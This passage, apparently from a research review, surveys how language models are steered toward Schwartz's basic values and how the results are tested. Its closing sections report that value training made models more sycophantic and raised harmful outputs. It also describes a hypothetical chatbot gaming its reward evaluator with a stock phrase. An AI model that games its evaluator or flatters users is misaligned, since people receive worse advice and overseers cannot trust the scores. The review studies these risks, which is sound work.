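Direct preference optimisation and activation steering worked well in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study but had almost no effect in Nie and colleagues' study. The training data may explain the difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used pairs of advice-style responses, while Nie and colleagues used survey statements and their opposites, which are very different from a verdict on a Reddit post. A developer who wants to change the advice a model gives should probably train it on examples of advice.

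Some values and models are also hard to steer. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, power and achievement were among the hardest values to match. *VALUEFLOW* prompted ten models to support or reject values, either slightly or strongly. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions, but Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved when told to reject benevolence or universalism, which many developers would consider a good thing. Conformity barely changed in either direction. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target dominated, and instructions to reject other values mostly only weakened them. Prompts are therefore a poor way to specify a complete value profile. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that activation steering methods that better reproduce Schwartz's circle also behave more consistently across values.

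### What happens after the first reply

Most of these tests look at single responses. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, about situations where self-direction conflicted with security or universalism with power. The researchers could push the assistant and the user towards the same value or opposite ones.

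They steered the assistant with a fixed prompt or with activation steering, and also tried an adaptive version of each. With the adaptive prompt, a judge model checked for drift and triggered reminders. Adaptive activation steering was weaker when the model's internal state already pointed towards the chosen value.

Without steering, the models tended to favour self-direction over security, and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user promoted opposing values, the value that the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which side promoted it.

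The effect of a prompt could also fade quickly. In one set of conversations, a prompt steered Qwen3-14B towards self-direction while the user argued for security. Self-direction led by 2.1 standardised points in the first reply, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second reply onwards. Llama 3.1 8B drifted even when the prompt and the user both promoted power, and by the seventh turn it was leaning towards universalism again.

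Activation steering held its direction better than prompting, but it could make the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards security, it began repeating itself in loops, and its coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28. Steering it towards self-direction left coherence at about 90. The adaptive version reduced the loss of coherence but didn't prevent it, and the direction that caused loops varied by model and pair of values. Users would notice loops more easily than drift from a prompt, because a drifting model still writes fluently.

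These measurements are rough. Liscio and colleagues estimated the values from the model's internal state with a simple classifier, and did not check its estimates against human judgements of the conversations. They trained it on three datasets (by Qiu, Mirzakhmedova and Yao, each with colleagues) whose labels record different things. The classifier also measures only the gap between two values, so a shift towards security could mean that security rose or that self-direction fell.

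### Which method suits which use

No study has compared all these methods on the same task, so the table combines results from different models and tests.

| Method | Data in the study | Changing the target | Effect on content | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAlign | About 8,000 labelled responses and 15,000 prompts | Train the model again | Some loss of helpfulness | The value scores behind each reward |
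| Survey answers | 594 statements, expanded to 16,000 examples | Train another adapter | No serious loss on tests of knowledge and maths | The statements and their ratings |
| VISA | About 45,000 rewrites | Change the target numbers | Facts mostly kept | The original next to the rewrite |
| Prompt | None for the prompt itself | Change the wording | Slightly weaker logic | The instruction |
| Activation steering | Contrasting texts for each value | Change the vector or its strength | Text can break down | A vector that people can't read |

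BaseAlign suits a developer who wants one fixed profile for every user and has the resources to label responses and retrain. Its strongest results concern safety, so a developer whose aim is safety should first check whether ordinary preference training on a current model works as well. Survey answers are an easy way to study what happens when a single value becomes weaker, but they are too sensitive to wording for a product that people rely on.

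VISA is most useful when the facts should stay the same for everyone. A health service could use it to explain the same vaccine to readers who care most about family and to readers who care most about independence, and staff could check each rewrite against the original. For personal advice, it makes sense to start with a prompt that includes a few relevant values, because the model can then change what it recommends. If the prompt has too little effect, developers with access to the weights can add adapters. Activation steering is riskier, and developers would need to test it in both directions for each model.

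A company might want to combine two of these methods by training a cautious profile into the model and letting users adjust it with prompts. Liscio and colleagues' results suggest that this could disappoint users whose values differ from the trained ones. If a model's existing bias usually overrides prompts, training it strongly towards security would make it harder for a user who prefers adventure to get adventurous advice for more than a turn or two.

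## Effects on other values and on safety

Training a model towards one value can change its other values. The value circle predicts some of these side effects, and researchers have recently begun to measure them. They have also found that changing a model's values can make harmful responses more or less likely.

### What the value circle predicts

To turn Schwartz's theory into a numerical prediction, suppose the ten values are equally spaced around the circle, 36 degrees apart, and training one value moves each of the others by the cosine of the angle between them. Schwartz gives no exact distances, so this is only a rough model. If training raises achievement by 1, the other values should change like this:

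| Angle from achievement | Values | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 36° | Hedonism, power | +0.81 |
| 72° | Stimulation, security | +0.31 |
| 108° | Self-direction, conformity | −0.31 |
| 144° | Universalism, tradition | −0.81 |
| 180° | Benevolence | −1.00 |

All ten changes add up to zero, as they should for value priorities, because nobody can rank everything higher.

A language model may not follow this pattern, because it doesn't have to divide its time between achievement and benevolence as people do. But it learned from text that people wrote, in which ambition and kindness may often conflict, so training could still push the two values in opposite directions.

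BaseAlign's reward compares a response with the target on each of the ten values separately, so it does not account for these links. Yao and colleagues' main target includes achievement together with benevolence and universalism, although Schwartz places achievement in a group opposed to the other two. It also includes security but not power, which lies between achievement and security.

In the rough model, a profile has one peak and declines smoothly towards the opposite side of the circle. The best-fitting profile of this kind explains only 19% of the variation in the target, compared with an average of 22% for five values picked at random.

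### Incoherent or merely demanding

Whether such a target makes sense depends on what it means for values to conflict. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, distinguish values that conflict in a particular situation from values that always conflict. Frugality and quality conflict when a sturdy table costs twice as much as a flimsy one, but not when both cost the same. They argue that a free market and a regulated economy conflict whatever a legislator does. They call a set of values inconsistent only if it contains a pair that always conflicts.

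The BaseAlign target is coherent by that definition, because achievement and benevolence don't always conflict. For example, a nurse who studies hard to qualify for intensive care can act on both values at once.

The target is still demanding, because BaseAlign scores every response against all five values. Schwartz says people pursue opposed values in different acts and at different times, but a model gets the maximum reward only if it supports all five in the same reply. *PICACO* (2025), which presents a prompting method, treats it as implausible for one response to embody all ten values, so it tests sets of four. Even four is too many for many questions. A user who asks how long to boil an egg needs a number, and a model that tries to work in universalism will give a worse answer.

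The conflict with achievement is milder than Schwartz's circle suggests, because FULCRA seems to label completing the task as achievement, and doing a task well rarely requires unkindness. A developer who used Schwartz's own definition of achievement would probably encounter the conflict more often.

Scoring the average of, say, 100 replies would make the target less demanding. The model could then support achievement in career advice and benevolence in a conversation about a grieving friend. But the average could hide a bad pattern, such as the model being kind only when kindness requires no sacrifice from the user.

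### The Value Alignment Tax

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how far a change in one value is accompanied by changes in others. A language model wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 value items, the model then wrote one action that expresses the item and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a father makes pancakes while his wife hurries to get ready for work. He expresses hedonism by pouring plenty of syrup on the pancakes, and suppresses it by ignoring his craving for coffee and cooking for the children.

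Chen and Shen had the tested models rate the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering the models. They converted each rating to a score between −1 and 1, reversed the sign for actions that suppress a value, and averaged the scores under each basic value. A value's shift in a scene is the difference between its average scores before and after steering.

Suppose steering a model towards achievement produces these shifts:

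| Scene | Achievement | Power | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| School | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Election | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.275** | **0.175** | **−0.025** |

Going by the averages, benevolence hardly changed. But it fell in the two scenes where achievement rised most, and rank correlations reveal this. The correlation is 0.8 between achievement and power, −0.8 between achievement and benevolence, and −0.4 between power and benevolence. A value's tax is the square root of the sum of its squared correlations with the other values:

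tax(achievement) = √(0.8² + (−0.8)²) = 1.13

Power and benevolence each have a tax of 0.89. The tax for the whole system combines all three:

system tax = √((1.13² + 0.89² + 0.89²) / 3) = 0.98

(The published formula also includes each value's correlation with itself. That would make every system tax at least 1, and the reported ones are all below 0.2, so Chen and Shen presumably left it out.)

Squaring removes the signs, so when achievement rises, a rise in power counts as much as a fall in benevolence. Chen and Shen intend this because they regard any unplanned link between values as a loss of control, even if the link is welcome.

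They steered four models towards security and away from power, hedonism and stimulation by putting example decisions in the prompt. The table gives the gain (the change in the intended direction) followed by the system tax, for eight examples.

| Value steered | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.11 |
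| Power | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Hedonism | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.09 |
| Stimulation | 0.51 / 0.11 | −0.14 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.12 |

Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes. For example, GPT-4o-mini gained 0.09 on security with a tax of 0.14, while Qwen3-4B gained 0.09 on power with a tax of 0.10. But the tax varies far less than the gain. GPT-4o-mini moved the wrong way on stimulation and still had an ordinary tax of 0.12.

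These taxes are also small. If the calculation above is right, a system tax of 0.12 with ten values corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between the shifts of two values. Some of that could be noise. Researchers could check by measuring the tax after a prompt change unrelated to values.

In a separate experiment, Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power. With direct preference optimisation, the gain was 0.120 and the tax 0.126 at checkpoint 120. By the last checkpoint, 348, the gain had slipped to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158, so stopping early would have been better on both counts. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, never gained more than 0.029. (The paper's text credits supervised fine-tuning with the higher gain, but its table shows the opposite.)

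The evidence that the trade-offs followed the circle is weak. Chen and Shen conclude that the tax recovers the circle's structure, and three neighbouring values, conformity, tradition and security, frequently had the highest taxes. But a proper test would have to show that neighbours rise and fall together and that one value falls when its opposite rises. A measure without signs can't show this. Chen and Shen also report that strongly linked pairs often came from distant parts of the circle. Some of these may be opposites that moved in different directions, as the theory predicts, but others may contradict it.

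### Asking for several values at once

*VALUEFLOW* sorts the ten models it steered with prompts into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed least; Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 changed moderately; and Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most.

The models' response also depended on the value. Models readily expressed more hedonism on request, but it was harder to get them to express less. Support for security shifted mostly downwards because it was already strong and had little room to rise.

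Conformity hardly changed in the main tests, but it was easier to reduce when the prompt named its parts separately. On a scale from −10 to 10, models told to reject conformity still scored 4.7 in one test. When told to reject both following rules and avoiding upsetting people, they scored −1.7. The more specific instructions may have been easier to act on.

The effects of requesting two similar values roughly added up, but requests involving opposed values interfered with each other. When a prompt asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one often dropped sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose slightly. We would expect this from the circle, since the two values are almost opposite each other.

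When a prompt requested five values at once, the strongest positive request dominated, and another value could fall even though the prompt asked for more of it. Conformity fell in this way when universalism was the strongest request. A user who sets five value sliders in an app would therefore mostly get the value with the highest setting, and might get less of another value after raising its slider.

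Some of the low scores come from refusals. One prompt asked models to play a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and to choose between a charity donation and a personal luxury. Claude 4 Sonnet declined because the role could normalise harmful attitudes towards loved ones. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, and most of the other models kept it.

Refusals and failed attempts look the same in a steerability score, so developers should count refusals separately. It may be sensible for a model to refuse to play someone who is indifferent to their family, but a user who isn't traditional would just be frustrated if the model refused to give tradition less weight.

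### Value profiles and harmful responses

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, towards 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with one basic value or one higher-order group rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose answers were closest to those extremes. The researchers used arguments labelled by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues to train the model to write arguments that fit a profile and then to rate its agreement with statements about values.

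They gave the models 3,000 toxic sentence openings, generated ten completions for each, and recorded how often at least one completion was toxic.

| Model | At least one toxic completion |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% |
| Value profile in the prompt, no training | 17.7% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries | 17.6% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% |

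The training arguments weren't toxic themselves. Only five of more than 8,000 texts had an automatic toxicity score above 50%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models write what a person with the trained values might write, including the harmful parts. But training on one-sided arguments about controversial topics could also make a model more aggressive, whatever the target values are. Training on the same arguments with shuffled value labels would help separate these causes.

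The increase may also depend on the model. In a bias test of Gemma 3, value training raised the share of negative completions about certain social groups from 6.8% to 19.6% in the smallest version, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in a version 27 times larger.

To link particular values to particular risks, Choi and colleagues tested the 154 models on 1,030 harmful instructions in 25 categories. They then estimated how the share of harmful responses changed with the weight of each value.

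| Value with more weight | More harmful responses | Fewer harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
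| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | | Tailored financial advice, including fraud |

Some of these links, but not all, match research on people. Psychologists have associated hedonism with delinquency, for instance, and security with less tax evasion and bribery. But people who value power tend to be more violent, while the models trained towards power were less likely to help with violence. Choi and colleagues trace this to the training data, where arguments about power are often arguments for preventing violence.

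They find the link between universalism and deception hard to explain, and suggest that the models may have treated deception as serving the common good. The link could also be due to chance. Ten values and 25 categories make 250 possible links, so about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none were real.

To reduce these risks, Choi and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to disregard the value linked to a risk. They tested this on the three strongest links between values and risks in one of their two sets of instructions, using 11 trained models for each value. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful).

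| Risk and linked value | Original model | Trained models | Trained, told to be safe | Trained, told to disregard the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 |

Even before the remedy, the trained models were slightly less harmful here than the original. The links come from comparing trained models with each other, so they don't establish that training a model towards universalism makes it more deceptive than it was before training.

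In the trained models, the line about the value worked better than a general instruction to be safe. In three newer models without value training, the safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons. For sexual content, the safety instruction lowered Gemma 2's score from 4.22 to 2.94, while the line about self-direction lowered it only to 4.15.

The remedy also requires a developer to know in advance which value is linked to which kind of request. Telling a model to disregard universalism is an odd way to prevent deception, because it could also reduce the model's concern for the person being deceived.

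Value training can make a model safer. BaseAlign made Alpaca-7B more harmless, using a target that Yao and colleagues had chosen for its association with safety. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) describes models trained on subsets of preference data that express 15 different values. Training on positive values increased safety and also brought out related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. But training on any of the 15 values made the models more validating and sycophantic, which a test for toxic text would miss.

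### When values change during training

A model's values can shift at any stage of its training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. These stances are a rough guide to values, because people can oppose the same immigration policy for different reasons.

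The models' stances changed most during fine-tuning, often very early. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca's synthetic instructions, neutral answers became no more likely, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

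Preference training on a standard dataset had less effect, though one method raised support by 27 points on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, where the preferred and rejected responses in a pair usually take similar stances.

They tested this explanation with 9,453 new pairs, in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive responses as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a simpler variant, raised it by 15, and PPO, the algorithm BaseAlign uses, didn't raise it. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting point probably prevented the change, since a smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

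A developer who wants to change a value with preference pairs therefore needs pairs whose two responses clearly differ on that value. The fine-tuning data is the first thing to check if the goal is to keep the model's values unchanged.

Later stages can matter more in other models. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that an open model, Olmo 3 7B, expressed more safety-related values after supervised fine-tuning and fewer after direct preference optimisation. According to MATS, a research and mentoring programme, most of the later change came from the model refusing fewer requests. Sun and colleagues could also predict the changes fairly well from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Developers may therefore be able to screen a dataset before training on it.

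### Checks before offering a value profile

A developer should measure all ten values before training and after each stage, using the same scenes every time. The results should be compared scene by scene, because an average can hide a value that rises in some scenes and falls in others. They should also show whether each value rose or fell, so that the developer can see whether benevolence fell as achievement rose. It also helps to train a second copy of the model on similar text without a value target, because if benevolence falls just as much in that copy, the target didn't cause the drop.

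Every profile a developer offers needs its own safety tests, since a profile that reduces one risk can increase another. Five profiles are easy to test, but if users can set each of the ten values to −1, 0 or 1, there are 59,049 profiles, too many to test them all. The developer can instead test the extremes and a sample of real users' profiles, as Choi and colleagues did. Running their 1,030 harmful instructions on 154 profiles takes about 159,000 responses, which a language model can grade. The tests should also cover sycophancy and count refusals separately. If profiles in some regions of the circle produce harmful responses, the developer can remove them from the menu.

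## Testing whether a trained model has the intended values

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to give security more weight. The training worked if the chatbot now favours security more than before, even in conversations unlike the training examples. Researchers mainly check this by giving the model a questionnaire made for people, scoring the text it writes, or making it choose between actions.

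These tests can give different results for the same model. For example, a chatbot might rate itself on a questionnaire as very similar to someone who avoids danger, but still reply enthusiastically when a user asks for advice about putting her savings into a friend's restaurant. If it had access to her bank account, it might transfer the money without checking the amount.

| Test | What it measures | What can mislead | What a pass would show |
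|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the model rates descriptions of people or goals | Option order, wording, memorised questions, role-play | The model can describe the intended values consistently |
| Scored text | The values an evaluator finds in the model's responses | The evaluator's errors, and phrases that exploit them | The model expresses the values in that kind of conversation |
| Choices | The action the model picks or carries out | Actions that fit several values, missing options, the surrounding software | The model acts on the values in situations like those tested |

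### Questionnaires made for people

A questionnaire is quick to run, and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of thousands of people. But *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi et al., 2025) notes that the standard questionnaires are probably in models' training data. A model could therefore reproduce a familiar pattern of answers that has little to do with how it behaves.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the values a model expresses in one conversation relate to each other as they do in a person. People who rate dominance highly usually rate caring lower. The researchers gave six models Schwartz's revised 57-item questionnaire, 300 times with each of five prompts. They mapped the correlations between the 19 values it measures, rotated each map to fit the one for the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study, and added up the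 squared distances that remained between the two maps.

The plain prompt asked how much each described person "is like you". The other prompts told the model to answer as someone with one stated value (such as obeying all rules and laws), with a certain age, job and hobby, with a short life story, or with a certain name. The table gives the distance from the human map (lower is closer) at a setting that allows some randomness.

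| Model | Plain | One value | Age, job, hobby | Life story | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

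Naming one value in the prompt brought every model much closer to the human pattern. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked following rules first, compared with 16th for people, and caring 18th, compared with first for people.

The plain prompt's poor results may partly come from a lack of variation. Two values can correlate only if both vary across conversations. People differ, but 300 runs of one model with one prompt are nearly identical, so the correlations mostly reflect noise. Naming a different value each time adds variation along Schwartz's own dimensions.

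The models seem to have learned how values relate to one another. When a prompt named one value, they rated its neighbours on the circle almost as highly, and in most models the ratings fell steadily with distance from it. But this tests how well a model plays a role. A chatbot trained to value security might also rate conformity and tradition more highly, as the circle predicts, but a chatbot without that training could give the same answers if a prompt told it to play a cautious person.

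Rozen and colleagues found in early tests that small changes in wording had little effect on models' answers. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that answers changed a lot with the format of the questions. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

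Both findings can be true. If reversing the options raises a model's answers by the same amount in every conversation, its average scores change but the correlations between its value scores don't. The problem resembles the failure of scalar invariance in surveys of people. A developer who reports that training raised a model's security score from 4.1 to 4.6 is comparing averages, which the answer format can shift.

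Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. The distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the distance between countries. It fell to 1.94 times when a program optimised the prompt on half of the questions. They conclude that another country's population is a better guide to a country's views than a model playing its citizens. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because national averages smooth out individual answers. A single real citizen would probably also be further from their country's average than a neighbouring country is.

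The answer options in a test also affect its results. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues later got a similar result when the model had to prefer one country, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. Its forced answers could still matter in a task where it has to choose, such as allocating scarce medicine, but they are poor evidence that it would rank lives when it doesn't have to.

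### Items based on real requests

To get closer to ordinary use, Han and colleagues collected 104 requests from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. About 46 people rated each response by answering "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" They also filled in the 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. A response became a test item for a value such as benevolence only if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' scores on that value.

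This ties each item to values that people report having, instead of values that a labeller sees in the text. It also lets in some items by chance. The researchers checked 5,200 pairs of a response and a value, and 549 had a strong enough correlation, positive or negative, to pass. With 46 raters, more than 200 pairs would be expected to pass by chance even if no response were related to any value. Repeating the ratings with new people would remove most of these.

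The researchers then asked 44 models the same question about the responses, using three wordings and reversing the options for each. Most models put benevolence, security and self-direction highest, and tradition, power and achievement lowest. Smaller models often gave similar scores to every value. This may not reflect a balanced profile, since a model that doesn't understand the items could produce the same scores.

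When the researchers told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score on the test rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They infer that the model lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Another possible explanation is that the items, which were validated only on people, don't separate the two values in a model. People can compare a response with their own thoughts, but it is unclear what a model compares it with.

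*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) used a sorting task so that participants could not rate everything highly. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, and the top column held only eight. Their sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, centred on protecting others, civic decency, and liberty with accountability. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings. The table shows three of the models at the lower setting, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

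| Model | Agreement between its own rankings | Match with the human structure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same ranking every time but matched people worst of the three, so a stable answer isn't necessarily humanlike. This contrast is partly a result of the method, which derives the human structure from differences between people and a model's structure from differences between its own repeated rankings. When a model's rankings are nearly identical, there is almost no variation to analyze. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same ranking every time, so the measure couldn't be calculated for them.

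The match is still poor in a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. When Zheng and colleagues compared each model's average ranking with the most similar human viewpoint, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Rozen and colleagues often found correlations above 0.8 between models' and people's rankings of the 19 values. Averaging several items per value hides disagreements about single statements, and ranking 140 statements at once is also much harder than rating them. With a reworded prompt, GPT-5.1's new ranking correlated with its old one at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other.

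### Scoring what a model writes

Most people use a chatbot by reading what it writes, so its responses are more direct evidence than its questionnaire answers. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed the method that Ye's team later used to score its 693 model "subjects". A language model breaks a text into short statements, and a separately trained evaluator estimates whether each one supports or opposes a value:

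score = P(supports) − P(opposes)

The text's score for a value is the average score of the statements that concern it. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the savings to keep six months' expenses in reserve (0.9 for security) and to take the chance while she is young (−0.5). The average is 0.2. A reply that mildly supported security throughout would get the same score, so the separate statements are worth keeping.

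On 200 questionnaire items about values left out of its training, the evaluator correctly judged whether each item supported or opposed the value 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Unlike chatbot replies, these items are written to express one value clearly. Ye and colleagues also compared the method with an established tool that counts value words, using blogs by 791 people. The two tools' scores for the same higher-order value correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09, which the researchers call weak but in the expected direction. Counting words is crude, so the new tool may well be better, but agreement this low does little to confirm it.

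Han and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about labelled text. They showed people samples from the datasets of Qiu and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues, and found that the people who agreed with a text held the value on its label for only 5% of Qiu's texts and 10% of Yao's. The remaining labels aren't necessarily wrong. Advice to leave a burning building clearly supports security, but nearly everyone agrees with it, so agreement doesn't reveal how much a reader values security. A high score from an evaluator trained on such labels therefore shows which values appear in a response, not that the model resembles a person who holds them.

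The evaluator that supplied the rewards in training can't also judge the result, because training favours any response that evaluator scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose an evaluator gives credit for security whenever a response contains the phrase "to be on the safe side". The chatbot could learn to add that phrase when it recommends investing all the savings in the restaurant, which would raise its security score without making the advice any less risky.

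The distances from the target values that Yao and colleagues reported have this weakness. A second evaluator that made different mistakes would have made them more convincing. Two evaluators trained on the same labels will share the errors in those labels. Even evaluators with different training may both misclassify concern for strangers as kindness to friends, since many language models do. The safest check is to have people score a sample of responses from before and after training without knowing which is which.

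### Choices in situations

People often fail to act on values they sincerely hold, and a model's statements can also differ from its choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested models for this difference using Schwartz's 56 value items in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In one task, they asked a model whether it agreed with a value. In another, they asked it to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. They averaged the responses over eight prompts for each task.

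They report "substantial misalignment", based mainly on F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.56. These scores make the mismatch look worse than it was, because the researchers calculated F1 for the "disagree" answers, which made up only 20% to 30% of the total. The many cases where a model agreed in both tasks don't count towards the score. Overall, between 14% and 19% of the pairs didn't match.

A fairer comparison is with the mismatches we would expect if a model's choices were unrelated to its statements. The last column estimates these expected mismatches from the published scores and counts.

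| Model | F1 | Actual mismatches | Mismatches if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% | about 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.2% | about 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% | about 22% |

GPT-4o-mini's statements about whether it agreed with a value predicted its choices fairly well, but GPT-3.5-turbo's were almost useless for this. GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always chose the action that expressed the value, even in about 1,400 cases where it had said it disagreed with that value.

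Some of the mismatches probably come from the actions themselves. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions and judged that 88% expressed the value correctly and 80% were harmless. A model that avoids a harmful option may be responding to the harm rather than the value. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a model had rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Those choices could reflect a desire for control or just ordinary project management.

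Models' choices also depend on how researchers pose the question. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write contrasting versions of job applicants' cover letters, for example one individualist and one collectivist, and asked five models to judge them. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. So did having the model rate the letters separately instead of comparing them, and telling it that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of the role may be reasonable, since a coach and a manager can want different things from a letter, but the other two effects are harder to justify.

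These choices are all answers to questions, but researchers can also observe what an AI agent does when it uses tools to carry out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task contains an unstated conflict between two values, and another language model scores the agent's steps using a detailed guide that psychologists checked. The value profiles of four models differed markedly between multiple-choice questions and tasks that presented the same conflicts.

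The researchers ran 14 models with the same basic harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. They then tested three of the models in other harnesses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh of Schwartz's ten values in the basic harness and second in a harness called OpenClaw. The effects varied by model, with OpenClaw raising the conformity score by 2.62 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 0.58 for Kimi K2.5.

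Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness moves values about as much as changing the model family, but their figures don't quite support that. In about three-quarters of cases, the harness moved a model's score on a single value by more than 1 point, and they compare this with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models. But those gaps are between averages over many values, which vary less than scores on single values. On respect for authority alone, the models ranged from 2.09 to 7.80. The harness still clearly matters, so testing a model in one harness doesn't test a product that runs it in another.

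### Why the profiles disagree

The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* from September 2026, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each with 625 background situations. That makes about 150,000 queries per model, or 16 million in all, although the researchers report 31.8 million without explaining the difference. The answers of advanced models clustered tightly and lay far from the human average. The closed models in the main results were 0.98 from that average and the open ones 0.75, while the average distance between people was 0.53.

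Stimulation came first for nine of the twelve closed models listed, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The other tests give a very different picture.

| Study | What the models did | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | Answered survey questions | Most often stimulation | Not listed |
| Han and colleagues | Rated responses to real requests | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Tradition, power, achievement |
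| Dong and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Security, self-direction, universalism | Hedonism, stimulation, benevolence |

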